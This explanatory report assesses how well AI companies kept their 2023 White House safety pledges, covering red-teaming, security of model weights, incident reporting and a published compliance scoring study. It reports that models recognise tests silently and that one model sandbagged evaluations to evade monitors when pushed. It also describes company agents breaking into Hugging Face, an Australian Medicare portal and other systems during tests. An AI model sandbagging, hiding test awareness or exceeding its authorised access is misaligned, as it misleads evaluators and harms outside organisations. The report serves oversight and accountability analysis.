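These figures measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it does so unprompted or changes its behaviour as a result. The conversations from real use also came from public collections, which may differ from a company's actual traffic. But recognising a test can affect behaviour, at least under laboratory conditions. Li and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers changed how models behaved on safety matters by altering the internal signals associated with test awareness.

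According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside group declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model remarked so often that it was in a test. The problem is harder to handle when a model doesn't mention that it is being tested. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this model could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. He agreed with the company that this was not yet distorting the results much. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic's methods underestimate the problem in that later model, but it doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

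OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected when the company pushed it to evade its monitors. OpenAI had set out to provoke this behaviour, so the result does not show that the model does this by default. A checker would still have to consider that a low score on a weapons test might understate the model's ability.

This was probably a minor problem for the models of 2023. The earliest case Li and colleagues mention is a 2024 anecdote about Claude 3 Opus. The problem now limits every checker, even one with full access to the company's records.

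### Did Meta have to test for self-replication?

The pledge's wording made it hard to hold a company to it, as one dispute shows. In July 2024, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported criticism from Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who had assessed companies' safety work for AI Lab Watch. He said Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could replicate themselves, a danger the pledge explicitly mentions. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company did not specifically test for self-replication but did assess its models for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be considered a precursor.

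Meta's answer doesn't fit the pledge's wording well. The White House listed cyber capabilities and self-replication as separate items, and a test for one is not obviously a test for the other. The cyber item covers finding and exploiting software flaws. To replicate itself, a model has to get a copy of its weights, find a computer powerful enough to run them, and get the copy working. Hacking might help with the first two steps, but it isn't always necessary. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, so a Llama model could have downloaded its own weights and, with access to a payment account, rented a server.

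Meta has a defence, because the pledge requires "significant attention" to self-replication when a company designs its testing regime, but does not literally require a separate test. If Meta's staff had considered the danger, concluded that their models were far too weak at the component skills, and written down why, that might be enough. Meta could also have argued that the July scope clause did not cover any Llama model because none surpassed the industry frontier.

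On the natural reading of the pledge, a company that does not test for a listed danger has not given it significant attention, unless it can show its reasoning. Meta's reply to Transformer gave no such reasoning. Meta therefore probably fell short of the pledge for any model in scope, though a breach is not proven. Its test plan would largely settle the question.

The case against Microsoft is weaker because the company may have run tests without publishing them. Transformer printed no reply from Microsoft. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that even where companies claimed comprehensive red-teaming, "we don't actually know the results". The companies had promised to disclose their red-teaming procedures publicly, so Microsoft's apparent silence could itself fall short of the pledge, but only if the pledge covered one of its models.

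### The public exercise at DEF CON

The White House did support one large test by outsiders. In August 2023, about three weeks after the first companies signed, visitors to DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, tried to make chatbots misbehave. Writing for the White House in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) said its science office had helped the organisers design the challenge. He described the event as in line with the companies' new commitments, including external testing by independent experts.

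TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* counted 2,244 participants, who sent 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations. Each participant had 50 minutes on a secured laptop with a model chosen at random from those of eight developers. The 21 challenges included finding credit card details and getting a model to make discriminatory statements. Michigan Public (2023) reported that participants attacked the models with words rather than code.

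According to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*, the organisers' report on the exercise the following year concluded that the chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules but very easy to lead into factual errors. The report's authors included employees of Cohere and Google, which had both supplied models. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* quotes the authors' statement that they worked independently. They also sent the report to the companies and other partners for review before publishing it.

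But the DEF CON exercise could not test compliance with the pledges. The White House had announced it in May, before the pledges existed, and only four of the first seven signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) are on TechRepublic's list of participating developers. Conversations averaged nine or ten messages, which can be enough to reveal that a chatbot is biased, but not whether a model would help a trained chemist through months of work or copy itself to another server.

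The participants at DEF CON ran their own tests, while the pledge covered tests that companies would run or commission for future models. Nobody there had a company's test plan, internal results or record of a release decision. A company could have done very well at DEF CON and then released its next model without any outside testing.

A year after the first pledge, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, still wanted to know how AI companies carried out red-teaming in practice. It sent people to the 2024 event partly for that reason. In *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, CSET welcomed the organisers' increased attention to process and rigour.

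## Why was the security pledge hard to check?

In the third pledge, the companies promised to restrict access to unreleased weights, store them securely and run a programme to detect insiders who might steal or leak them.

The White House text adds one standard for the insider programme, which should be "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". A company that guarded its trade secrets badly could therefore guard its weights just as badly and still meet that part of the pledge. The pledge also doesn't require a company to tell the government or anyone else if someone steals its weights.

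### Why a company can't recall stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights has a complete working copy of the model. The company can't monitor that copy or switch it off, whereas it can change a stolen password.

RAND, a US research organisation, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief who had a model's weights would need little else to run it. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta's LLaMA, for example, appeared online in March 2023, four months before Meta signed the pledges.

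Inspectors have to check security while the defences still seem to be working, because finding a weakness after a theft can't undo the theft. Similarly, a restaurant inspector has to find badly stored food before anyone eats it.

### Secrecy protects good and bad companies alike

A company that published details of how it guards its model weights would help attackers plan. RAND accepts that AI companies have security information they "cannot effectively or responsibly communicate externally", and its recommended measures against state-backed attackers include designating details of the security system as sensitive. A well-protected company may therefore publish very little about its security.

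A company with poor security can publish just as little about it and give the same reason. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes OpenAI as saying that it provides its best models through an online interface so that "the model weights, source code, and other sensitive information remain controlled". OpenAI may well have had excellent controls, but a company with poor ones could have made the same statement.

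Wang and colleagues scored the signatories on public documents, and the average for model weight security was 17%. But a zero meant only that they had found no public evidence, and they acknowledge that companies may have withheld some information for security reasons.

Secrecy is a weaker excuse for withholding basic facts. A company could probably publish how many people can copy its weights, or when outsiders last tested its defences, without helping attackers much. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, for example, it announced that it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems holding its weights. Wang and colleagues also think companies can probably disclose more without harming their security. Readers would still have to trust that the disclosures were accurate.

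To tell a company that kept the security pledge from one that didn't, someone would have to inspect both in confidence and publish only whether each had kept it. US bank examiners work under similar secrecy, reading a bank's internal records and keeping their findings from the public. Nobody had the right to inspect an AI company this way. Even Biden's executive order required only reports.

### What a security standard could look like

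RAND interviewed 32 experts, including senior security staff at frontier AI companies, and defined five security levels. Each level describes the attackers a system can probably stop and includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | The company logs which accounts open the weights, and when |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | An accredited outside firm tests the defences |
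| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | The company caps the number of people with access |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Four independent layers of security protect the weights |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The company isolates the weights from all outside networks, except in production |

In 2024, RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve with existing technology.

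RAND also catalogued 38 attack routes in nine groups, including compromised passwords, dishonest employees, insecure suppliers and physical break-ins. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these routes. Strong protection against one group does not make up for weak protection against another, so an inspector who examined only a company's software could miss a poorly guarded data centre.

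The pledge does not specify a RAND security level, and "appropriately secure" could mean level 2 or level 4. A company that promised a robust insider threat programme arguably promised something close to level 3, because level 3 addresses insiders, unlike level 2. But fifteen of the sixteen companies signed before RAND published its levels, so this is at best a reasonable reading of the pledge.

### Inspecting a company at level 3

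An inspector could start by pulling the list of people with access from the servers and counting the names. At level 3, RAND would allow at most 20 people to copy the weights. Another 50 could work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and 100 could run their own code on them through a system that restricts what comes out. Under the pledge, by contrast, a company could give access to 400 researchers as long as their jobs required it.

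The inspector would then look at how those people use the weights. Under RAND's level 3, even authorised staff should not normally be able to read the whole file and copy it. One option is to limit the data that can leave the server each year to less than 1% of the weights' size. RAND gives the example of a limit of 400 kilobytes per hour:

400,000 bytes × 8,760 hours ≈ 3.5 gigabytes per year,

or about 0.35% of a model that takes up one terabyte. The inspector could look up the limit and test whether the server enforces it. RAND recommends a large safety margin, since a compressed or partial copy might still be useful to a thief.

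Several other measures have similarly clear answers:

- Do several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy of the weights?
- Do at least two people approve every change to sensitive code?
- Do employees' devices get critical security updates within two days?
- Does every route from a public area to the machines pass at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints?

Other measures require judgement. At level 3, for example, RAND calls for an "elite external team" with "substantial funding" to test the defences, and two competent inspectors could disagree about whether a particular firm is good enough.

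The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about the caps on access to model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless far fewer people have access, perhaps only the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND also acknowledges that popular software for studying how models work internally requires full access to the weights, which none of its level 3 options for ordinary use allows. A company might therefore fall short of level 3 partly because of its safety research.

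RAND describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A government would have had to settle these disputes and choose a security level before it could pass or fail anyone. Still, the benchmarks are specific enough to show that the pledge could have been much easier to check.

In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extended the framework from weights to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. It proposes five matching levels and identifies 44 attack routes. Know-how is harder to guard because some of it can leak in a short conversation. The 2023 pledge does not cover know-how, so a company could protect its weights perfectly and still lose much of the knowledge needed to build a rival model.

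According to RAND, the lower levels of the newer framework closely match practices that most frontier developers "might already be implementing". Three years after the first pledges, even specialists did not say for certain whether companies had basic security measures in place.

### What ordinary security certificates cover

Many technology companies already let outsiders examine their security because business customers ask for proof. The best-known forms are SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certification.

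SOC 2 is a report, not a certificate. An accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The auditor might, for example, pick a sample of former employees and check whether the company closed their accounts on time.

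ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company assesses its own risks, chooses controls to deal with them, and explains why it left out any of the controls the standard lists. A certification body then checks whether the company has such a system and follows it. Certificates usually last three years, with smaller audits in between.

Both are better evidence than a company's own statement, and they show that confidential inspection can work. A SOC 2 auditor, for example, reads internal records, and customers normally see the report only after agreeing to keep it confidential.

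The company defines which systems a SOC 2 or ISO 27001 audit covers, so an audit of a chatbot service may not include the research computers that hold an unreleased model. Neither audit requires a system to withstand a criminal syndicate or a foreign intelligence service. Neither limits how many people can copy a model's weights, so a company that gives 400 people that access could pass both.

RAND sees a similar weakness in general frameworks such as NIST's, which let each organisation set its own requirements. Companies can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what good security requires. A SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate is therefore some evidence that a company has basic protections like those at RAND's levels 1 and 2, at least on the audited systems. It is weak evidence that the company could stop a determined insider.

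### Why outsiders mostly learn about failures

When a company's defences work, outsiders usually see nothing. A company that has stopped every thief looks much like one that nobody has attacked, or one that has had its model weights stolen without noticing.

Many security failures also stay hidden. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The public learned of the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI from the press more than a year later.

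This makes a lack of bad news weak evidence of good security. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that someone has stolen a company's weights, and that only one in ten such thefts would become public. If no report appears, the observer should lower the estimate to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18%.

A known security failure can make a company look less secure than it is. A company that detects and announces an intrusion may have better security than a competitor that detects nothing.

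### The theft of Google's trade secrets

The best-documented insider case at a signatory involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer who worked on Google's AI supercomputing systems. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors alleged that he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer.

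In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported in August that a federal judge had thrown out part of the conviction. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, the judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The ruling removed the espionage counts but left the trade secret convictions in place. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day short of 12 months in prison.

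The United States later sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, Hess (2026) reported on 21 October in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Ding was by then appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Ding took chip and data centre secrets rather than model weights, and his last upload came eleven weeks before Google signed, so the case does not show that Google broke the pledge. But the pledge's standard for a company's insider programme is the protection the company gives its most valuable trade secrets. Ding was able to upload such secrets for almost a year, and he still worked at Google seven months after his last upload. The public learned these details because prosecutors had the power to obtain evidence and brought a case, and there would be no court record of an insider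 whom nobody caught.

### Unauthorised access to models in 2026

Several companies confirmed or alleged misuse of their models or systems in 2026, but none of the cases below is a confirmed theft of a signatory's frontier weights.

In April, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Claude Mythos, a model it had given only to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. Bloomberg had made the matter public a day earlier, when it reported that a small group had gained access. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reported that the access allegedly came through an outside vendor. Anthropic had found no sign of a breach in its own systems.

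The Mythos report suggests a weakness in how Anthropic or its vendor controlled access. It doesn't show a breach of the third pledge, because people can use a model without being able to copy its weights. An inspector would still want to examine the vendor, since RAND's level 3 requires suppliers with access to sensitive material to be as secure as the AI company.

Two months earlier, Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of using its released models to train their own. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports Anthropic's claim that they created more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude. RAND's catalogue includes this kind of imitation, but the pledge covers who can access the weights and where the company keeps them, so a company could fulfill it and still have a competitor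 imitate its model. The public knows about this case because Anthropic chose to disclose it, and the figures are Anthropic's own.

OpenAI disclosed a different kind of failure in August. Its own AI agents had gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure during security tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This shows that OpenAI's internal defences were imperfect, but that access did not necessarily include the weights. To judge whether OpenAI had kept the pledge, an inspector would need to know what that part of the system contained and how OpenAI had separated it from the weights.

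The clearest confirmed case of outsiders reaching model weights happened at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses and has not signed the pledge. The company discovered a breach on 6 October. In its first notice, it reported no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, according to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). About a month later, Fireworks announced that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026). The Taiwanese report describes the incomplete models as model weights.

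Fireworks never made the pledge, so it could not have broken it, but its changing account of the breach matters to anyone relying on a company's word. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reported that the software company Notion, a customer, heard about the incident on 2 November. Four days later, Fireworks told Notion that the attackers might also have reached its customers' data. The first notice may have been honest but wrong, because investigators had not finished their work.

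## Why could governments not tell what information was withheld?

The second pledge, on sharing information, is harder to check than the security pledge because an official would have to ask about events that perhaps only the company knows happened. An inspector checking the security pledge would at least know what to ask for, such as the list of people who can open the weights file.

The White House text lists three subjects for information sharing: trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards. Checking what a company shared is much harder than checking whether it joined a forum, as the pledge requires, because forums usually publish their membership.

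The pledge doesn't list reportable events or set a deadline, so each company decides whether and when to mention, for example, a model that deceived its testers. It also doesn't name a specific recipient, so a company that wanted to tell "the U.S. government" about a dangerous model could have written to the Commerce Department, the FBI or the White House.

### An empty inbox

Suppose an AI company sent the Commerce Department no reports in 2024. Officials could not tell from that alone whether the company had no incidents or had ten and reported none of them.

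Receiving a few reports doesn't help much, because

reports received = incidents × share the company finds × share of those it reports,

and the official knows only the number of reports. Four reports could mean that the company had four incidents, found them all and reported them all. They could also mean that it had 40 incidents, found half of them and reported a fifth of those it found (40 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 4).

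Officials also can't ask good follow-up questions about something they have never heard of. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to the company asking it to publish its logs and say when it first learned of the attack (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week after his deadline. In a second letter from his office, Casar called the reply insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs.

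Casar could press for answers about the Hugging Face attack because it was public. By 31 August, OpenAI had also known for at least 19 days that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website, but it had not yet told even the Australian government. Casar therefore had little chance of knowing to ask about it.

### Duties triggered by an event

In other industries, a defined event triggers a duty to report. In the United States, aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of any accident and of certain serious incidents, including in-flight fires and flight control failures.

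Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation normally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to tell its regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If it doesn't have all the facts by then, it can send the rest later. It must also keep a record of every breach, including those it does not report, so that the regulator can check its decisions.

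Even when reporting is mandatory, a company can stay silent, and the regulator may not know that anything happened. But if the regulator later learns of an in-flight fire that an airline never reported, it has found a violation. If a US official had learned of an unreported incident at an AI company, the company could have replied that it was still working toward sharing information, as it had promised.

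The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading AI companies support, makes a similar distinction in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It describes information sharing as a continuing exchange that depends on trust, and incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated authority after a defined event. In these terms, the 2023 pledge covers information sharing but not incident reporting.

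The Forum also warns that reporting duties can go wrong. If the definition of an incident is too broad, the authority may receive so many reports that it misses the serious ones. Companies will share less voluntarily if they expect regulators to punish them for it. Short deadlines can produce unreliable reports when a company hasn't worked out what happened. The Forum's members would have to file these reports, so they have an interest in narrow rules, but the warnings are sensible reasons to write a reporting rule carefully. The Forum itself treats reporting and voluntary sharing as complementary.

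### What the Forum and the Consortium passed on

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, the same month as the first pledges. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's executive director still listed only these six members when he testified to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026). Ten of the sixteen signatories were therefore not members.

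The Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement to share information in March 2025, twenty months after the first pledges. It covers flaws in models and their safeguards, threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent the previous year working with the companies' experts and lawyers on the scope and the legal protections. Some delay was understandable, because competitors who exchange confidential information risk violating antitrust law.

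The agreement restricted sharing to member companies, so it gave governments no information. Even if OpenAI had immediately told the other five members about a dangerous new capability, no government would have learned of it through the agreement.

The public can learn very little about what the members send each other. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum announced in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that its members had "successfully shared" information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks. The update does not give the number of reports, any dates or the senders' names, so one or two companies could have supplied nearly everything.

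By May, the Frontier Model Forum said the exchange had led to concrete safety improvements at member companies. This may well be true, but outsiders can't check it. The Forum still said it was working to "explore" sharing with governments.

The Frontier Model Forum has good reason to keep some of this material secret, since attackers could use a working jailbreak. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes a scheme for sorting which results of biological safety tests companies should publish, which they should share only with trusted experts and which they should keep private. But the Forum could probably publish how many reports each member sent in a year without helping anyone attack a model.

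The US AI Safety Institute Consortium was closer to the government, since NIST set it up. All sixteen signatories joined, which was enough to meet the firmest part of the second pledge.

Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies gave the government non-public information through the Consortium. They credited only OpenAI and Anthropic with sharing such information, under separate agreements with the institute. They relied on what companies had published by the end of 2024, so they could have missed information that other companies shared privately. The public knows even less about such sharing than the government, which knows what it received.

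### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved non-public files. The Australian government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct who knew what, and when. The dates below are in Australian time.

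| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 92 |
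| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public | 97 |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June because it was still the 18th in the United States. Counting from that date to the Australian date of the email gives 84 days instead of 83.

The first 54 days of delay were mostly due to late discovery. OpenAI found the breach while searching through billions of past agent runs, after the Hugging Face attack came to light. A reporting rule alone would not have got Australia a warning in June, because OpenAI does not appear to have known about the breach then.

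The next 29 days were late reporting. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more facts before contacting anyone. He said OpenAI had since learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. European data protection law already deals with this problem by letting organisations send the details later.

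OpenAI also had to choose whom to tell. It wrote to an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, and nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported Kwon's explanation that staff saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He added that the company had been trying to "come up with a standard to apply to our voluntary actions". Three years earlier, OpenAI had promised to work toward sharing information with governments, but it still had no settled procedure for doing so.

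The Australian government was responsible for some of the delay. The email took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, and the government's own systems had not detected the intrusion. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay but also wanted investigators to find out why those systems had failed.

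Kwon agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

### Anthropic's breaches

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. The earliest incidents dated to April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic started looking for such incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and identified all three the next day. It notified the organisations on 27 July but was still trying to reach one when it published its account.

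Anthropic took three days to start notifying the organisations and six to tell the public, but it took between 85 and 114 days to discover the earliest breach, depending on when in April it happened. Anthropic reported much faster than OpenAI did in the Medicare case, but it was slower to discover what its models had done. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the breaches either. Anthropic's account does not mention notifying a government.

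Anthropic's first search had missed a fourth incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that it happened in January and that Anthropic did not discover it until August. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine, after widening its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million.

An official who read the July disclosure would have counted three incidents when there were at least four, even if Anthropic had reported everything it knew. Anthropic also told the Australian inquiry that it had looked for breaches like OpenAI's and found none in Australia, but its search could have missed some too. The assurance is still more useful than silence, because it commits Anthropic to a claim that someone could later disprove.

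OpenAI's 29-day delay would have violated a 72-hour deadline that starts when a company learns of a breach, but the deadline would not have covered the months before Anthropic looked for breaches. Such a deadline could also reward companies that don't look, since they save the money a search costs and have nothing to report. According to Information Age, OpenAI had said the week before the Australian hearing that it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its search for past incidents. To speed up discovery, a government would have to require companies to monitor their agents, or get the right to examine the logs itself. Monitoring seems to help. Kwon said OpenAI now watches its models in real time during tests, and that this let it alert the government of New South Wales to a later breach within 48 hours.

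These timelines are available because OpenAI and Anthropic eventually disclosed the incidents. Nobody can calculate the average delay for incidents that companies never disclose, and companies don't always come forward first. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers revealed an episode involving OpenAI's agents and a German wiki, which OpenAI had apparently chosen not to disclose.

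### Did the 2023 pledge cover these incidents?

It is debatable whether the information-sharing pledge covered the Medicare and Anthropic breaches. The pledge covers safety risks and dangerous capabilities. On most readings, an agent that breaks into a government website without being asked is a safety risk and evidence of a dangerous capability. The pledge also isn't limited to released models, so it doesn't exclude these incidents just because they happened during internal work or testing.

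The companies could reply that the incidents revealed no new capability. Kwon called the Medicare breach "not super-sophisticated", and Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to operational failures than to problems with the models' values. The companies could also say that they made the pledge to the White House and that it names no country except the United States. The text refers to "governments" in the plural, but OpenAI could fairly argue that the pledge did not require it to report to Australia.

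The incidents probably fall within the subjects the companies promised to work toward sharing, but OpenAI did not clearly break the pledge by waiting 29 days, because the pledge set no deadline. Either company may also have told US officials in confidence before it told the public. To rule this out, an official would have to ask every agency the company might have contacted, because the pledge named no office to receive such reports.

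## What did researchers learn by scoring the companies?

The pledges gave nobody the right to see the companies' records, so researchers had to check compliance using whatever the companies had published. In the most thorough check, Wang and colleagues turned the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each one for all 16 companies. On average, a company got a yes on about 53% of the questions. This score measures how much evidence the companies had published, so the share of promises they kept could be much higher or lower.

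### How the scoring worked

Wang and colleagues based each question on the wording of the pledges. They split the security pledge, for example, into three questions, on secure storage, insider threats and access to the model weights. They then wrote down what would count as a yes. Inflection restricted access to data and code, but that was not enough to earn the point for the question about weights.

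The researchers accepted only material that a company had deliberately released by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, blog posts and usage policies. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They collected the main documents by hand, then used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for anything they had missed. If a question concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

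Two of the researchers independently scored every question, giving a source and a quotation for each score, and the whole team discussed the cases where the two disagreed. The team also published its reasons for all 480 scores. This is a strength of the study because some of the reasons are open to dispute and readers can check them.

### What the companies scored

OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). IBM got 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, and Cohere 43%. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI each got 37%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

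Adding up the points in the score sheets that Wang and colleagues published gives the following totals for each pledge:

| Pledge | Questions | Points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 3 | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| 2. Information sharing | 4 | 33 of 64 | 52% |
| 3. Security of model weights | 3 | 8 or 11 of 48 | 17% or 23% |
| 4. Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 11 of 32 | 34% |
| 5. Watermarking | 4 | 59 of 64 | 92% |
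| 6. Public reports | 7 | 72 of 112 | 64% |
| 7. Research on societal risks | 4 | 35 of 64 | 55% |
| 8. Large social problems | 3 | 17 of 48 | 35% |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for red-teaming that covers all the dangers listed in the first pledge. Amazon and Meta didn't get it because the researchers found no sign that either company had tested for self-replication or the effects of tool use. Google didn't get it because they found no sign of testing for the effects of tool use. The researchers may not have applied the standard quite evenly. In explaining Anthropic's point, they mention national security, weapons, and trust and safety, but not self-replication or tool use. Elsewhere in the score sheets, they credit Anthropic with publishing tests of autonomous replication, but they cite nothing on tool use.

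OpenAI and Anthropic were also the only 2 of the 16 to get the point for sharing non-public information with the government. Five companies had published safety tests for severe risks such as biological weapons. All 16 got the point for describing what their models can do, which also helps them advertise. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, with an average of 74% against about 40% for the other ten companies. Each member got two points for belonging to the Forum, and without the two questions behind those points, the gap shrinks from about 34 percentage points to about 31. The members may well have better safety practices, but they also build some of the most advanced models and publish long technical documents about them, which gives a scorer much more to find.

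### Do the numbers hold up?

The study exists in several versions, and their figures don't always match. The overall average is 52%, 53% or 54%, depending on the abstract. The score sheets total 252 or 255 points out of 480, depending on how one counts Palantir, so the average is 52.5% or 53.1%. The share of companies credited with sharing information with each other is 44% in one version, 56% in another and 50% in the score sheets. These differences don't change the conclusions.

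The discrepancy on weight security is larger. The average is 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results of the peer-reviewed version. According to the same results, 11 companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7%. Even if all five remaining companies had scored 66.7%, the average would have been only

5 × 66.7% / 16 ≈ 20.8%,

so 22.9% can't be right on that description. The score sheets show where it came from. Wang and colleagues gave Palantir all three points by default because, to their knowledge, it did not develop frontier models. This makes 11 points out of 48, or 22.9%. In their text, however, they count Palantir among the companies with zero, which leaves 8 points out of 48, or 17%. The lower figure is the better one to use, since it fits the rest of the paper and rests only on evidence about companies' security.

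The scores also depend on who did the scoring. The two researchers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, which the paper calls substantial agreement. But two people who each say yes about half the time will often agree by luck. If both had handed out points at random at the final rate of 53%, they would have agreed on about

0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 50%

of the scores. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between scorers, corrects for this:

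(0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.51.

A kappa of 0 means the scorers agreed no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agreed. Researchers usually call a value around 0.5 moderate agreement.

The two scorers disagreed on 117 scores, or about seven per company, and seven points are worth 23 percentage points of a company's total. Another team reading the same documents could have ranked Nvidia above IBM or Adobe above Cohere, but it is very unlikely to have ranked Apple above OpenAI. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the pledges, and an official applying the same text would have had the same trouble.

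### Easy points and missing points

Companies averaged 92% on the fifth pledge, watermarking, but 8 of the 14 with full marks got them by default because their flagship models did not produce sound or images. Among the 16 companies scored, the eight that did not get marks by default averaged about 84%, which is still the best result for any pledge.

The default points matter more in comparisons between companies. Adobe and Inflection both scored 37% overall. Each got four points for watermarking, Adobe for work such as a tool that checks the origin marks attached to a file, and Inflection for not making an image or audio model. Without the questions that did not apply to it, Inflection's score falls to 7 out of 26, or 27%.

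The average score of 34% for bug bounties, schemes that reward outsiders for reporting flaws, is probably too low. A company can keep the fourth pledge either by setting up a new scheme or by including AI systems in an existing one, but Wang and colleagues scored these options as two separate questions. Google therefore got only half marks for extending its existing scheme to cover generative AI. If either option is enough, 8 of the 16 companies (50%) had published evidence of keeping this pledge.

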